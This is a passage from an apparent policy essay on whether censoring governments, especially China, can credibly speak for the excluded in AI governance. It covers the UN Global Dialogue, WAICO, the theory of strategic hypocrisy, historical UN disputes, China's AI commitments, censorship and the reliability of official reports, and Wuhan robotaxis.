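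Civil society was only partly defeated. The final resolution keeps an open call for panel members, a multistakeholder plenary and human rights as a topic. It also encourages donors to pay for "representatives and stakeholders of developing countries" to travel. The bloc did not get the plenary of governments or the two separate tracks it wanted. But the last changes to the text favored governments over stakeholders.

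Kenya negotiated for the bloc over the eight months and Iraq spoke for it, and the bloc's published statements do not show which members wanted what, so its position cannot be treated as China's. At the adoption, the G77 said that it had stressed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" and "a strong intergovernmental framework". CSIS found that many governments in the Global South emphasised states' right to shape the panel, while many Western ones preferred independent experts. A small democracy might reasonably fear that an "independent" process would mostly select people from well-known Western universities. The negotiation therefore supports the view that governments can ask for a voice while limiting other people's, but it does not show that only repressive governments do so.

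### Who took part in Geneva

Far more countries attended the first full Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July 2026, than had joined any of the earlier initiatives the UN counted, though the United States was absent. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 stakeholder organisations. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) gives 2,200 from over 100 countries.

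Civil society had a real part in the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The organisers planned for one government representative and one stakeholder representative to co-chair each thematic session, according to CADE's *UN begins organising thematic leadership for AI governance summit*. Raman Jit Singh Chima spoke for a civil society network in the high-level governmental segment (*APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, 2026). Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, write that more than half of the written suggestions sent beforehand came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other stakeholder group.

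Five civil society coalitions reviewed the meeting in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They thanked the co-chairs but found that women and Indigenous peoples were among the "critical voices" that were underrepresented, and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly. The coalitions asked for help with visas, especially for people from the Global South, and for a way to contribute for people who could not attend or were not given a chance to speak. They also wanted speakers to receive confirmation of their slots and two weeks' notice of panel changes, which suggests that some had received neither.

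The coalitions also pointed out that the 2.2 billion people who are still offline are largely missing from the data companies use to build AI systems. Connecting them to the internet would not fix this by itself, and neither would giving their governments a seat in AI governance.

Some subjects were missing too. Aneja and Gupta, who work at an Indian research organisation, say that domestic surveillance hardly came up. As EJIL: Talk! notes, the statement of the G77 and China does not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Uruguay, which had spoken for the bloc in April, did refer to international human rights law in its own statement. A joint text for more than 130 governments tends to leave out whatever some of them dislike, so it is a poor guide to the views of its freer members, let alone those of their citizens. Japan's statement did not mention human rights either, so the omission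 alone is weak evidence of how a country treats its people.

In April the G77 asked for more time for the governmental segment and asked whether the organisers would publish a list of participating civil society groups in advance. Such a list could help a small delegation find partners, but a government could also use it to find out which of its critics were coming.

### Paris and New Delhi

Democracies also keep civil society at a distance. The organisers of the February 2025 Paris summit set up a steering committee and working groups that included outsiders, but Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) say in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* that these bodies had variable influence and that access to the main summit was restricted.

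The New Delhi summit a year later was more open. Members of the public could attend, and civil society sessions were on the official programme. Hickok and colleagues helped run one event there with over 400 participants. But the organisers kept civil society out on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and company executives. Hickok and colleagues write that the lasting image of the summit was Modi holding hands with mostly American technology executives.

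In *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, Maricarmen Sequera Buzarquis reports that civil society groups could not join the negotiations at either summit. Sequera Buzarquis works for TEDIC, a Paraguayan digital rights group that took part in civil society meetings around the New Delhi summit. People there often invoked the "Global South", Sequera Buzarquis says, but as a label applied from outside to very different countries.

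These accounts come from people who wanted more access, and hosts have ordinary reasons, such as security, to keep others out of a meeting of heads of state. Still, if France and India also leave people out, then being democratic does not entitle a government to speak for everyone in its country. Democracies differ from states that silence dissent mainly in what happens afterwards. Indian researchers criticised their government publicly, under their own names, within a month.

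### The vote on Xinjiang

Governments can also keep people's testimony off an agenda. In August 2022 the UN human rights office published an assessment of China's treatment of Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. It drew partly on interviews with 40 people with first-hand knowledge, 26 of whom said they had been detained or had worked in detention facilities in the region. The assessment described intrusive surveillance, including a police data system that flags people for investigation, and concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

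That October, Western governments proposed that the UN Human Rights Council debate the assessment, without asking it to condemn anyone. The Council rejected the proposal on 6 October by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions. The 19 were fewer than half of the Council's 47 members.

All 19 countries that voted against the debate were developing countries, including China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Senegal, Namibia, Nepal and Bolivia. Honduras, the Marshall Islands, Paraguay and Somalia voted for it. Argentina, Benin, Brazil, Gambia, India, Libya, Malawi, Malaysia and Mexico abstained, as did Armenia and Ukraine. China's ambassador had warned that any other developing country could be the next target. Here, appeals to solidarity among developing countries helped prevent a discussion of what people in one of them had said about their own government.

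Some of the 19 may have had better reasons than loyalty to China. Many developing countries dislike resolutions about single countries because they think powerful states escape them. In 2005 the Council's predecessor voted down a Cuban proposal about prisoners at Guantánamo Bay, with the United States and several allies against. Anyone can also still read the assessment despite the vote. But developing countries held most of the Council's seats, so the vote is a clear case in which a more equal distribution of seats among governments did not help the people concerned.

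### WAICO's members and political freedom

If governments need free citizens to back their claims, it matters which governments belong to WAICO. Freedom House, an American organisation, rates countries on political rights and civil liberties. Its 2025 ratings, which cover events in 2024, include these 18 of WAICO's 29 original signatories:

| Rating | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Free | Brazil, South Africa |
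| Partly Free | Indonesia, Kenya, Pakistan, Serbia |
| Not Free | Belarus, China, Cuba, Ethiopia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Nicaragua, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan, Venezuela |

Counting only the 12 in the last row, about 41 per cent of the founders were Not Free, compared with roughly 30 per cent of countries worldwide. The founders' share would be higher if any of the other 11 were also Not Free. Of the eight countries that signed at the end of July, Freedom House rated Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania and Vietnam Not Free, Georgia and Togo Partly Free, and Dominica Free.

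Freedom House relied for many years on US government grants, which gives China's defenders a reason to distrust it. A different index might put Kenya or Serbia in a different category, but is unlikely to do so for Belarus or Tajikistan.

The ratings show that many of WAICO's member governments cannot offer good evidence that their people accept what is said on their behalf. They do not show that WAICO will promote repression, or that these governments joined for bad reasons. Tajikistan, for example, may have joined because it wants better weather warnings. Brazil's rating of Free also does not mean that Brazilians had any say in the decision to sign.

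### Whether states are equal whatever their form of government

Defenders of the existing system can reply that states are equal members of the UN whether or not they hold elections. If only free countries could complain, dozens of governments would be shut out, many of them in Africa and Asia. Their citizens, who already lack a free press, would then have no delegate abroad either. Powerful democracies would also probably have the most say in which governments qualified.

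Colonial history strengthens this reply. Colonial powers often justified their rule by claiming that local leaders did not represent their people, or that the people were not ready to govern themselves. In 1960, the UN General Assembly called for an end to colonialism and declared that a lack of political preparedness should never be a pretext for delaying independence.

The reply is convincing about seats and votes. Vietnam's government can commit the country to a treaty, which no group of Vietnamese exiles can do. But sovereign equality concerns the rights of states and does not make a government a reliable source on what its citizens experience. Other delegates can accept Vietnam's vote as equal to Denmark's and still want to hear from Vietnamese workers before believing an official account of how AI affects them.

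Officials know many things that their citizens do not. A health ministry in an unfree country may have the best data on how a diagnostic system performs in rural clinics. A government's testimony is weakest where the government is itself the problem, for example when police use AI to track its critics.

### Whether civil society groups have a better claim

The civil society groups are also unelected, and rich countries' governments and foundations often fund them. Five of the seven organisations that signed the April 2025 letter have their main offices in Europe or the United States. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo helped found the Global Network Initiative, which published the five coalitions' review and collects fees from companies. Táíwò's argument also applies here, because people who can write a UN submission in English and get a visa for Switzerland are not typical of the poor.

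Such groups can also have different aims from the governments they criticise. The April letter opposed using the Dialogue to negotiate outcomes among governments, partly because the UN already had other forums for that. The G77 wanted policy recommendations and shared frameworks. A developing country that had waited years for a forum with some influence might well resent European organisations for trying to limit it.

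Opening a meeting to "stakeholders" lets companies in too. The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) also asked for an open, multistakeholder process for nominating the panel, wanted the panel to include people from the private sector, and welcomed non-binding outcomes. Governments that prefer an intergovernmental process can therefore say, with some justification, that they are protecting themselves from the firms they hope to regulate.

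Repressive governments make the problem worse by creating groups of their own. In 2025 the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists examined 106 organisations with official UN status from mainland China, Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. It found that 59 had close ties to the Chinese government or Communist Party.

These are good reasons to reject any claim by civil society groups to replace governments, but most of the groups want only to give evidence and influence the agenda. They do not need an electoral mandate for that. Saward's test is whether the people a group speaks for can hear and contradict it. A Kenyan data workers' union passes more easily than a foundation-funded office in London, and both pass more easily than a group that a ministry controls.

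Better funding would help with some of this. Sequera Buzarquis proposes public or multilateral funds, so that groups from developing countries don't have to depend on private donors, and confidential ways for organisations to contribute where speaking openly is dangerous. Confidential submissions would give the UN evidence from people whom the present arrangements miss. That evidence would also be harder to check, and governments accused in it would be entitled to ask how anyone knew it was true.

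## The view that states should be taken at their word and held to it

In its 2023 AI initiative, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs welcomed "civil organizations, and individuals" into AI governance alongside governments and companies. Another government could agree, and then ask when Chinese civil organisations and individuals will be allowed to take part. People who favour this approach think a censoring government's complaint is useful even if insincere, because by demanding a voice for the excluded, the government has publicly endorsed a principle that others can apply to its own conduct.

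Whether this changes anything depends on how far governments feel bound by what they say. Political scientists have two theories of how a government's statements can come to constrain it, and at least two earlier UN disputes resemble the one about AI.

### Why hypocrites sometimes have to keep their word

In *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000), the political theorist Jon Elster compared the convention that wrote the US constitution in 1787 with the French assembly of 1789–91. Delegates could bargain, using threats and promises, or they could argue about what was true or fair. Elster wanted to know why delegates who cared only about their own interests would argue at all.

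*L'usage stratégique de l'argumentation* (2005), the French translation of a 1995 chapter, gives five reasons why self-interested speakers appeal to principle. Speakers who seem to act on principle look less likely to compromise, so others give way, which helps those with little bargaining power. Talk of the public interest can disguise a private deal, and it can win over people who have no stake in the matter. An audience may punish anyone who openly pleads self-interest. An opponent who loses to an argument about fairness can save face.

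Holding states to their word would not work if everyone were selfish and knew that everyone else was too. In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process* (1995), Elster describes self-serving appeals to the public interest as "parasitic on genuine appeals". But he thinks a few sincere people may be enough to make many others imitate them.

Speakers who appeal to principle cannot choose just any principle. Elster's *Alchemies of the Mind* (1997) describes two constraints on them. The "imperfection constraint" is that a principle which suits the speaker too neatly looks suspicious. Rich people who want a tax cut, for instance, will be more convincing if they propose one that also helps some poorer people. The "consistency constraint" is that a speaker who drops a principle when it becomes inconvenient looks like an opportunist. Elster concludes that arguing, even when purely strategic,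 tends to produce fairer results than bargaining, an effect he calls the civilizing force of hypocrisy.

WAICO's voting rules may be an example. After years of demanding equal rights for all countries, China would have found it awkward to give itself a veto in the organisation it had proposed. It may have gone without one only to attract members, but the need to attract them is the kind of pressure Elster has in mind.

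The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who cannot go back on what they have said in public may gradually come to believe it, because continuing to say one thing and think another is uncomfortable. It is hard to know whether this applies to a foreign ministry, where the officials who wrote a text may have changed jobs by the time anyone quotes it.

The theory has serious limits, some of which Elster points out himself. He calls his claims about fairer results speculative and notes that speakers need to be consistent only if they want to deceive people about their motives. A neutral listener may accept a good argument from someone who is obviously selfish and inconsistent. A principle can also disguise a motive very effectively. In the 1920s Yale University wanted fewer Jewish students but did not want to announce a quota, so it adopted a policy of geographical diversity,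 which reduced admissions from New York.

Evidence on the effect of an audience is mixed. According to the encyclopedia, Daniel Naurin found that industry lobbyists in the European Union referred to their own interests more in public than in private. A study of activists found something similar. Elster's theory predicts the opposite, although a lobbyist whose members expect to hear their interests defended is in a different position from a diplomat addressing the General Assembly.

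Holding states to their word is also difficult because one principle can support opposite conclusions. At the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia, the small states argued for equal votes in the Senate as fair to states, while the large states argued for votes in proportion to population as fair to people. Both positions were impartial and suited the delegates who held them. China's texts on AI mostly appeal to equality between states, so critics who want to use them on behalf of Chinese citizens must rely on the smaller number of sentences that mention people.

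### How small concessions can lead to larger ones

Elster's theory is about speeches in an assembly. Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink developed a related theory about repressive governments in *The Power of Human Rights*, a 1999 volume whose centrepiece, as Risse and Ropp recall in *Introduction and overview*, was a "spiral model" of change. Lecture slides from the University of Oslo's *HR* set out its five stages:

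1. Repression: a government abuses its people, and activists gather information and attract attention abroad.
2. Denial: other countries condemn the government, which rejects the criticism. Its domestic opponents go around it and look for allies abroad.
3. Tactical concessions: the government makes cosmetic changes to reduce the pressure, but these strengthen the opposition. There is also a risk of backlash and cycles of violence.
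4. Prescriptive status: the government ratifies treaties and accepts that human rights norms are valid.
5. Rule-consistent behaviour: officials follow the norms as a matter of routine.

Entrapment happens in the third stage. A government that releases a few prisoners or signs a treaty to quiet its critics has stopped claiming that the norm doesn't apply to it. Critics can now quote its commitments, and it has to explain each new abuse in terms it has accepted.

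In October 1976, for example, Czechoslovakia's communist government printed two UN human rights treaties in the official register of laws. Less than three months later, Václav Havel and other dissidents issued Charter 77, which quoted the treaties and asked the government to obey them. The government imprisoned several of the dissidents, but the movement lasted, and Havel became president in 1989. However, the regime fell largely because the Soviet Union would no longer defend it. The Oslo slides also mention a rival explanation for the cases in the 1999 book, that domestic politics and economic growth were the main causes.

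The three editors returned to the model in *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013), which covers a wider range of offenders, including authoritarian great powers. They now thought their earlier work had said too little about how and under what conditions governments move from one stage to the next. The University of Oslo slides list five conditions that the later work added: whether the state is democratic, whether it controls its own territory, whether one central authority can carry out the rules, how vulnerable the state is to material pressure, and how vulnerable it is to social pressure.

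China does badly on most of these. It is authoritarian, and its economy is so large that few countries can put material pressure on it. It does have a capable central government, so when it breaks a promise, it probably didn't want to keep it. Katrin Kinzelbach's chapter on China in the 2013 book is titled "Resisting the power of human rights".

Social vulnerability, or how much a government cares what others think of it, is more promising. China's leaders want to look like champions of the Global South, so criticism from Brazil or Kenya might matter more to them than criticism from Washington. But the theory also relies on domestic opponents who can pass information to allies abroad. This suggests that others have a better chance of holding China to its word on how it runs an international organisation, which members can see, than on how it treats its critics at home.

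### The dispute over world news

In the 1970s developing countries complained about news much as they now complain about AI. Four Western agencies, Associated Press, United Press International, Reuters and Agence France-Presse, supplied most of the international news that the world's media used. Mustapha Masmoudi, a Tunisian minister, estimated that the big agencies produced nearly 80 per cent of the world's news flow but gave only 20 to 30 per cent of their coverage to developing countries, where about three-quarters of the world's people lived. However, a later study of 29 countries found that media everywhere paid most attention to their own region. Still, editors in Lagos often had to rely on a London agency for news of other African countries.

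Masmoudi and others called for a New World Information and Communication Order, mainly at UNESCO. Many of its backers censored their own press. Indira Gandhi's emergency government was censoring Indian newspapers in July 1976, when it hosted the conference at which non-aligned governments agreed to pool their news agencies' output. The Soviet Union supported a draft UNESCO declaration that would have made states responsible for what their media did abroad. Western governments saw this as a licence for state control. After two years of negotiation, UNESCO's members agreed in 1978 on a declaration without that clause.

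UNESCO's director-general had meanwhile appointed a commission under Seán MacBride, a former Irish foreign minister and a founder of Amnesty International. Its 1980 report, *Many Voices, One World*, came close to what supporters of the fifth view recommend. The commissioners accepted that news flows were unbalanced and that developing countries needed their own means of communication. They also called for an end to censorship and for journalists to have access to unofficial as well as official sources. The commission's Soviet member, Sergei Losev of the state news agency TASS, added a comment that censorship was a matter for each country's laws.

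Western governments made limited use of this opening. The United States proposed an aid programme for media in developing countries, and UNESCO's members set one up in 1980, but donors gave it little money. Ronald Reagan's administration then withdrew the United States from UNESCO at the end of 1984, which deprived the organisation of a quarter of its budget, and Britain left a year later. Both governments also complained about poor management, overspending and the politicisation of UNESCO's work.

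By 1989 UNESCO had a new director-general and a communication strategy based on the free flow of information, and the campaign for the new order was effectively over. The withdrawals probably helped to end it, along with the decline of the Soviet Union, and their defenders can point to this as a success. But negotiators had removed the clause on state responsibility six years before the United States left, so the withdrawals did not cause that.

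The justified part of the complaint achieved less. Western agencies continued to dominate international news, and the aid programme has raised little more than 100 million dollars in over four decades. Xinhua later met some of the demand by supplying African newsrooms with free or cheap news. Rejecting a campaign because censors support it can therefore leave another censoring government to meet the need behind it.

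At a UN and UNESCO seminar in Windhoek, Namibia, in 1991, African journalists revived the complaint in a better form. They asked for a press independent of governments and of anyone who controlled the materials and infrastructure that newspapers need. Their demand kept the original worry about dependence without giving ministries any power over what journalists wrote. Entrapment had little to do with this revival, though, and there is no good evidence that any government relaxed its censorship because it had supported a new information order.

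### The dispute over Asian values

In spring 1993, Asian governments met in Bangkok to prepare for a world conference on human rights in Vienna. In the Bangkok Declaration they accepted that human rights are universal, but wanted others to bear in mind "national and regional particularities" and differences of history, culture and religion. They objected to double standards and to human rights conditions on aid. They also asked for a more democratic UN and for recognition of a right to development.

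The governments had a case, because the Western states that lectured them had ruled much of Asia as colonies, later supported dictators there, and tended to treat hunger as less of a human rights matter than censorship. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's former prime minister, and Mahathir Mohamad, prime minister of Malaysia, went further and argued that Asian societies put family, order and the community before the individual, and that this had helped some of them grow rich.

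About 110 civil society organisations from the region had met in the same city a few days earlier and issued their own declaration. They too criticised the world's economic inequalities and insisted on social and economic rights. But they argued that universal standards have roots in many cultures, that nobody should trade one set of rights for another, and that defending human rights does not violate a country's sovereignty. Because these organisations came from the region, the governments could hardly dismiss their view as Western.

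The economist Amartya Sen gave the best-known reply in a 1997 lecture, *Human Rights and Asian Values*. He found little evidence that authoritarian government makes economies grow faster, and pointed out that no substantial famine had ever occurred in a democratic country with a relatively free press. He also thought Asia was too varied to have one set of values. The Indian emperors Ashoka and Akbar had defended tolerance, and Confucius did not recommend blind loyalty to the state. Sen noted that the people who spoke for Asian values were often officials. He was equally critical of Westerners who claimed liberty as an ancient Western idea, since Aristotle's defence of freedom did not extend to women or slaves.

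The result in Vienna was better than the one at UNESCO. In June 1993, 171 states agreed that the universal nature of human rights is "beyond question". They repeated the language about regional particularities but added that states have a duty to protect all human rights whatever their political, economic and cultural systems. They also affirmed the right to development, while stating that a lack of development does not justify restricting other rights. The United States, which had cast the only vote against the right to development in 1986, now accepted it. By taking part of the complaint seriously, Western governments got the Asian governments to sign a clear statement of universality.

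The effect of the signatures is harder to judge. Shortly before the conference, President Suharto of Indonesia set up a national human rights commission, which many people expected to be only for show. It later criticised abuses by the army, much as the spiral model predicts. Suharto fell in 1998, mainly because of a financial crisis, but the commission still exists.

China also made concessions. It signed the UN's main treaty on civil and political rights in 1998, and in 2004 it amended its constitution to promise respect for human rights. In 2008 Liu Xiaobo and other Chinese dissidents cited both in Charter 08, a manifesto modelled on Czechoslovakia's Charter 77. A court sentenced Liu to 11 years in prison, where he remained until shortly before his death in 2017. China has still not ratified the treaty. The right to development has not fared much better, since no rich country has accepted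 a binding duty to pay for it.

### What China has promised on AI, and what would honour it

China's 2023 initiative contains more usable promises than its critics usually notice. Most are vague, so anyone who wants to rely on them has to say what would count as keeping them. For each of eight commitments, the table gives an act that outsiders could observe and a reading that would make the commitment nearly meaningless.

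| Commitment | An act that would honour it | A reading that would empty it |
|---|---|---|
| "active involvement from multiple stakeholders" | WAICO admits independent civil society groups, including critics of its members, and publishes their submissions. | Only groups that a member government approves are stakeholders. |
| "wide participation and consensus-based decision-making" | China waits to settle WAICO's basic rules until most signatories have ratified the agreement. | Consensus among the first few members is enough. |
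| More "representation and voice" for developing countries | China pays into a travel fund for small delegations, and the UN decides who gets the money. | Attending a training course in China counts as having a voice. |
| AI available to the public "under open-source terms" | Chinese developers keep publishing their strongest models, and the government promises not to stop them. | Publishing older or weaker models is enough. |
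| Respect for the laws of countries that receive AI products | Chinese companies comply with orders from foreign regulators and courts. | A company can say that it does not operate in the country. |
| No bias by ethnicity or belief | China bans police software that sorts people by ethnicity and lets outside auditors check. | Measures against extremism are not discrimination. |
| AI that can be "reviewed, monitored, and traced" | Governments that buy Chinese systems can have their own experts test them. | Only Chinese regulators do the reviewing. |
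| No "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain | China guarantees developing countries an exemption from its export controls on rare earths. | China's controls protect national security, and only other countries' controls are coercive. |

Some of these readings are already in use. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the Chinese AI company DeepSeek how it handled users' personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority then restricted the service. The Chinese government did not write that reply, but an Italian diplomat could fairly ask whether the reply was consistent with the initiative.

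The commitment on ethnicity would be the hardest to enforce. In 2020 the American trade publication IPVM found a Huawei document about a test of facial recognition software that could send an alert when it recognised a Uyghur. Huawei said this was only a test. A ban with outside audits would affect how China polices Xinjiang, and the record of Charter 08 gives no reason to think that quoting a diplomatic text would achieve that.

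The travel fund would cost very little, and China would find it embarrassing to refuse because the G77 has already asked for the money. China would also find it hard to refuse members an early say over WAICO's basic rules, because it needs more of them to ratify and any of them can make this a condition of ratifying. These small requests would do the most for governments that have been left out, and they are more likely to succeed than requests on behalf of people whom governments have left out, including Chinese critics.

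Elster's work also suggests how to ask a state to keep its promise. Public debate makes it harder to argue openly from self-interest, but it encourages grandstanding and makes people reluctant to back down, so he recommends a mixture of public sessions and private committees. A government could therefore quote China's promise in an open meeting and then work out the details of civil society access in private, where Chinese diplomats could agree without appearing to have lost.

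The other governments must be willing to follow the principle too. American officials are badly placed to demand wide participation after their government stayed away from the Global Dialogue in Geneva. France and India could ask for civil society access to WAICO's negotiations, but China could reply that neither country allowed such access at its own summit.

### Changing what the words mean

The main objection to this approach is that a government can redefine a principle instead of obeying it. China has done this with the internet. Basu describes how American diplomats in the 1990s promoted a lightly regulated internet with open flows of information, run jointly by governments, companies and civil society. Beijing had to accept these norms internationally and limited its involvement, while at home it built the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites.

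China later adopted some of the vocabulary. In 2015 Xi told a conference in Wuzhen that governments, international organisations, internet companies, technical communities, non-governmental institutions and individual citizens should all play a part in governing cyberspace. The list is almost the same as the one in the 2023 AI initiative. In the same speech he defended "cyber sovereignty", the right of each state to control the internet on its territory. Over the next two years China brought in laws that put foreign non-governmental organisations under police supervision and tightened control of online content. By 2023 it was no safer for Chinese citizens to criticise how the internet was governed than it had been when Xi gave the speech.

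Redefinition is easier when a government can also supply the participants, as with the government-linked Chinese groups at the UN. Basu notes that such groups are now filling the space the United States has left, and many of them might take part if WAICO opened to civil society.

Iran, Russia, and democracies such as India and Indonesia have also moved closer to China's practice, using internet shutdowns, blocking or surveillance to control information. Basu attributes this mainly to domestic politics rather than imitation of China. But as a result, fewer governments would insist on the older meaning of an open internet, and the same could happen to words like "participation" in AI governance.

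Supporters of the approach can reply that a new meaning takes hold only if others accept it. Late one night at the first Wuzhen conference, in 2014, the organisers slipped a draft declaration under guests' hotel-room doors. It endorsed internet sovereignty, and the organisers hoped to adopt it the next morning, but they dropped it after some guests objected. Basu's doubt that developing countries will side wholesale with China rests on similar evidence, the limited effect of a decade of Chinese and Russian diplomacy about the internet.

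Vague wording can also be used against the people who wanted it. Damele, in *Argumentative Hypocrisy and Constituent Debates*, applies Elster's ideas to the assembly that wrote Italy's constitution after the Second World War. The Christian Democrats wanted the text to make marriage indissoluble, and the Communists did not. Their leaders settled on calling the family a "natural society", which each side could interpret in its own way. Italy legalised divorce in 1970 without changing those words. "Multiple stakeholders" could turn out similarly, provided someone keeps pressing for the broader meaning.

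This reply is convincing about international bodies but much less so about China itself, where the government can punish people for insisting on the broader meaning. Even in WAICO, it is unclear who would insist on it. Many member governments silence their own critics and would not want to admit independent groups. Brazil and South Africa are the obvious candidates, since both have active civil societies and enough influence to disagree with China. If all 38 founding members ratify, a contested decision to admit such groups would need at least 18 votes, so the two countries would have to persuade 16 others.

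## Whether silencing critics at home makes a state less reliable on AI risk

A government deciding whether to buy a Chinese AI system will want to know how the system has worked in China. Much of what it hears will come from Chinese officials, companies and media, who all work under censorship. Censorship does not affect the complaint of exclusion, which anyone can check against membership lists. But nobody abroad can look up how many Chinese workers have lost their jobs to AI, or what most Chinese people want done about it. On such matters, other governments have to decide how much to trust reports from a government that punishes people for bad news.

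### What a reassuring report is worth

Suppose an outsider thinks it equally likely that AI is or is not doing serious harm in some country, and then receives a report that is either reassuring or an admission of trouble. In an imaginary censored system, the report is reassuring 99 per cent of the time if there is no serious harm and 80 per cent of the time if there is. In an imaginary open system, the figures are 90 and 30 per cent, because an open press finds more of the real trouble and also raises more false alarms.

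Suppose an outsider receives one report from each of 200 censored countries, 100 where things are going well and 100 where they are not. The first group sends 99 reassuring reports and one report of trouble, while the second sends 80 reassuring reports and 20 reports of trouble. About 55 per cent of the reassuring reports are true (99 of 179), compared with about 95 per cent of the reports of trouble (20 of 21).

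| System | Reassures if things are well | Reassures if they are not | Chance that things are well, after reassurance | Chance of trouble, after an admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censored | 99% | 80% | 55% | 95% |
| Open | 90% | 30% | 75% | 88% |

Censorship therefore removes most of the value of a government's reassurances but leaves its admissions convincing. In this example, an admission from the censored country is slightly stronger evidence than one from the open country, because a government that dislikes bad news seldom invents it. That doesn't make up for what censorship conceals, since trouble stays hidden in 80 of the 100 troubled censored countries, compared with 30 of the open ones.

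All these figures are invented, and two matter most. The value of a reassuring report depends mainly on how much real trouble the censor hides. If the censor hid 40 per cent of it instead of 80 per cent, a reassuring report would raise confidence to about 71 per cent. The value of an admission depends on how rarely the government admits to trouble that doesn't exist. If it did so 5 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent, an admission would raise belief in trouble only to 80 per cent, less than in the open system. Governments sometimes have reasons to make false admissions, such as justifying new controls or appearing responsible to foreigners.

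The outsider's starting estimate also matters. An outsider who began 90 per cent sure that things were fine would think trouble only about 69 per cent likely after an admission from the censored country.

Confidence also depends on whether reports are independent of each other. A second reassuring report from an independent reporter in the open system would raise confidence from 75 to 90 per cent. Two newspapers that follow the same official instruction count as one report, so confidence stays at 55 per cent.

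### What China's censors remove

In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, began a two-month campaign against content that incites hostility or spreads pessimism. According to Global Voices' *China’s Cyberspace Administration is suppressing ‘pessimistic and negative sentiments’ online*, within a week platforms had banned four influencers with tens of millions of followers each. In the weeks before the campaign, platforms had also removed bloggers who showed how to live cheaply without a regular job.

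One of the four, Hu Chenfeng, had already been in trouble in 2023, when a video he made disappeared within hours. It showed what a 78-year-old woman could buy with her monthly pension of 107 yuan, about 15 dollars. Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* (2025) adds that the censors gave no reasons for the 2025 bans and that two of the influencers later returned.

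Neither account lists AI among the campaign's targets, but the campaign could still discourage people from talking about AI. A graduate who posts that AI has made her degree worthless is expressing the kind of pessimism the regulator dislikes, and when nobody explains the bans, cautious people are likely to avoid anything that resembles the banned material. This effect is plausible but very hard to measure.

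There is much less direct evidence that censors delete criticism of AI. China Digital Times, a site based abroad that documents Chinese censorship, added 31 deleted articles to its archive in September 2026. But *Deleted articles added to China Digital Times' 404 archive in September 2026* (2026) says that the archive holds only a small fraction of what disappears. The archive can prove that a particular article existed, but it can't show how much criticism of AI is missing. Criticism that survives is also hard to find, because Chinese users discuss sensitive subjects in coded language. Decoding it often takes deep cultural familiarity (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

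The controls are getting tighter. In November 2026 the Communist Party's theoretical journal published a year-old speech in which Xi told the authorities to stop "erroneous and harmful information" from spreading online. China Digital Times' *Netizen Voices* (2026) also reports more official warnings since September against VPNs, which people use to get round the national firewall. Universities and hospitals have bought systems that can identify VPN users. Domestic reports will have less competition as fewer people read foreign news.

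The clearest case of repression connected with algorithms concerns food delivery. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps set such tight time limits that riders had to break traffic rules. Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss* recounts that state media then criticised the companies, and that the government told them to loosen the limits in summer 2021. Earlier, in February 2021, Beijing police had detained Chen Guojiang, a rider who had organised thousands of others through group chats. They accused him of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", a charge that Chinese police often use against activists.

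In 2013, the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that Chinese censors tolerated much criticism but removed posts that might bring people together to act. If censors treat posts about AI the same way, news that an algorithm hurts workers may well get out, but outsiders are less likely to learn what those workers would demand if they could organise.

### Robotaxis in Wuhan

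Censorship in China evidently did not keep a complaint about AI and jobs from becoming very prominent in 2024. Baidu runs driverless taxis in Wuhan, and in late June of that year a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. About two weeks later a robotaxi hit a pedestrian, who was not badly hurt, and the argument spread across the country. According to a CNBC report carried by NBC New York, a hashtag about whether driverless cars were stealing people's rice bowls was among the top posts on social media. Liu Yi, a driver, told Reuters that "everyone will go hungry" (*China's drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace — and passengers*).

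According to Sixth Tone's *Baidu's Mass Robotaxi Rollout Stirs Heated Debate in China*, Wuhan's transport bureau responded that the taxi trade was "relatively stable" and that the city had 400 robotaxis, not the 1,000 that many people online had claimed. But local authorities had warned in May that there were too many ride-hailing drivers. They also said that those drivers averaged 13.2 orders a day, while a robotaxi completed up to 20. Sixth Tone is state-owned, so a careful reader could find both the good news and the bad in the official press.

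The outcry seems to have changed policy. Several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently told Matt Sheehan, who studies the field at the Carnegie Endowment, that it had made officials take job losses seriously. His *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* also repeats a story that drivers had paralysed the robotaxi service by repeatedly hailing cars and then cancelling. Sheehan could find no trace of this online. It may never have happened, or censors may have removed every mention, though he thinks it would be unusual for them to be so thorough.

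A second episode began on the evening of 31 March 2026, when about 100 of the robotaxis stopped in the middle of Wuhan's roads. Police blamed a "system failure" the next day (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). The Shanghai outlet Jiemian named a stranded passenger and mentioned videos of rear-end collisions (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026). The authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences, according to Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026), and four government bodies summoned eight self-driving companies and told them to inspect their systems.

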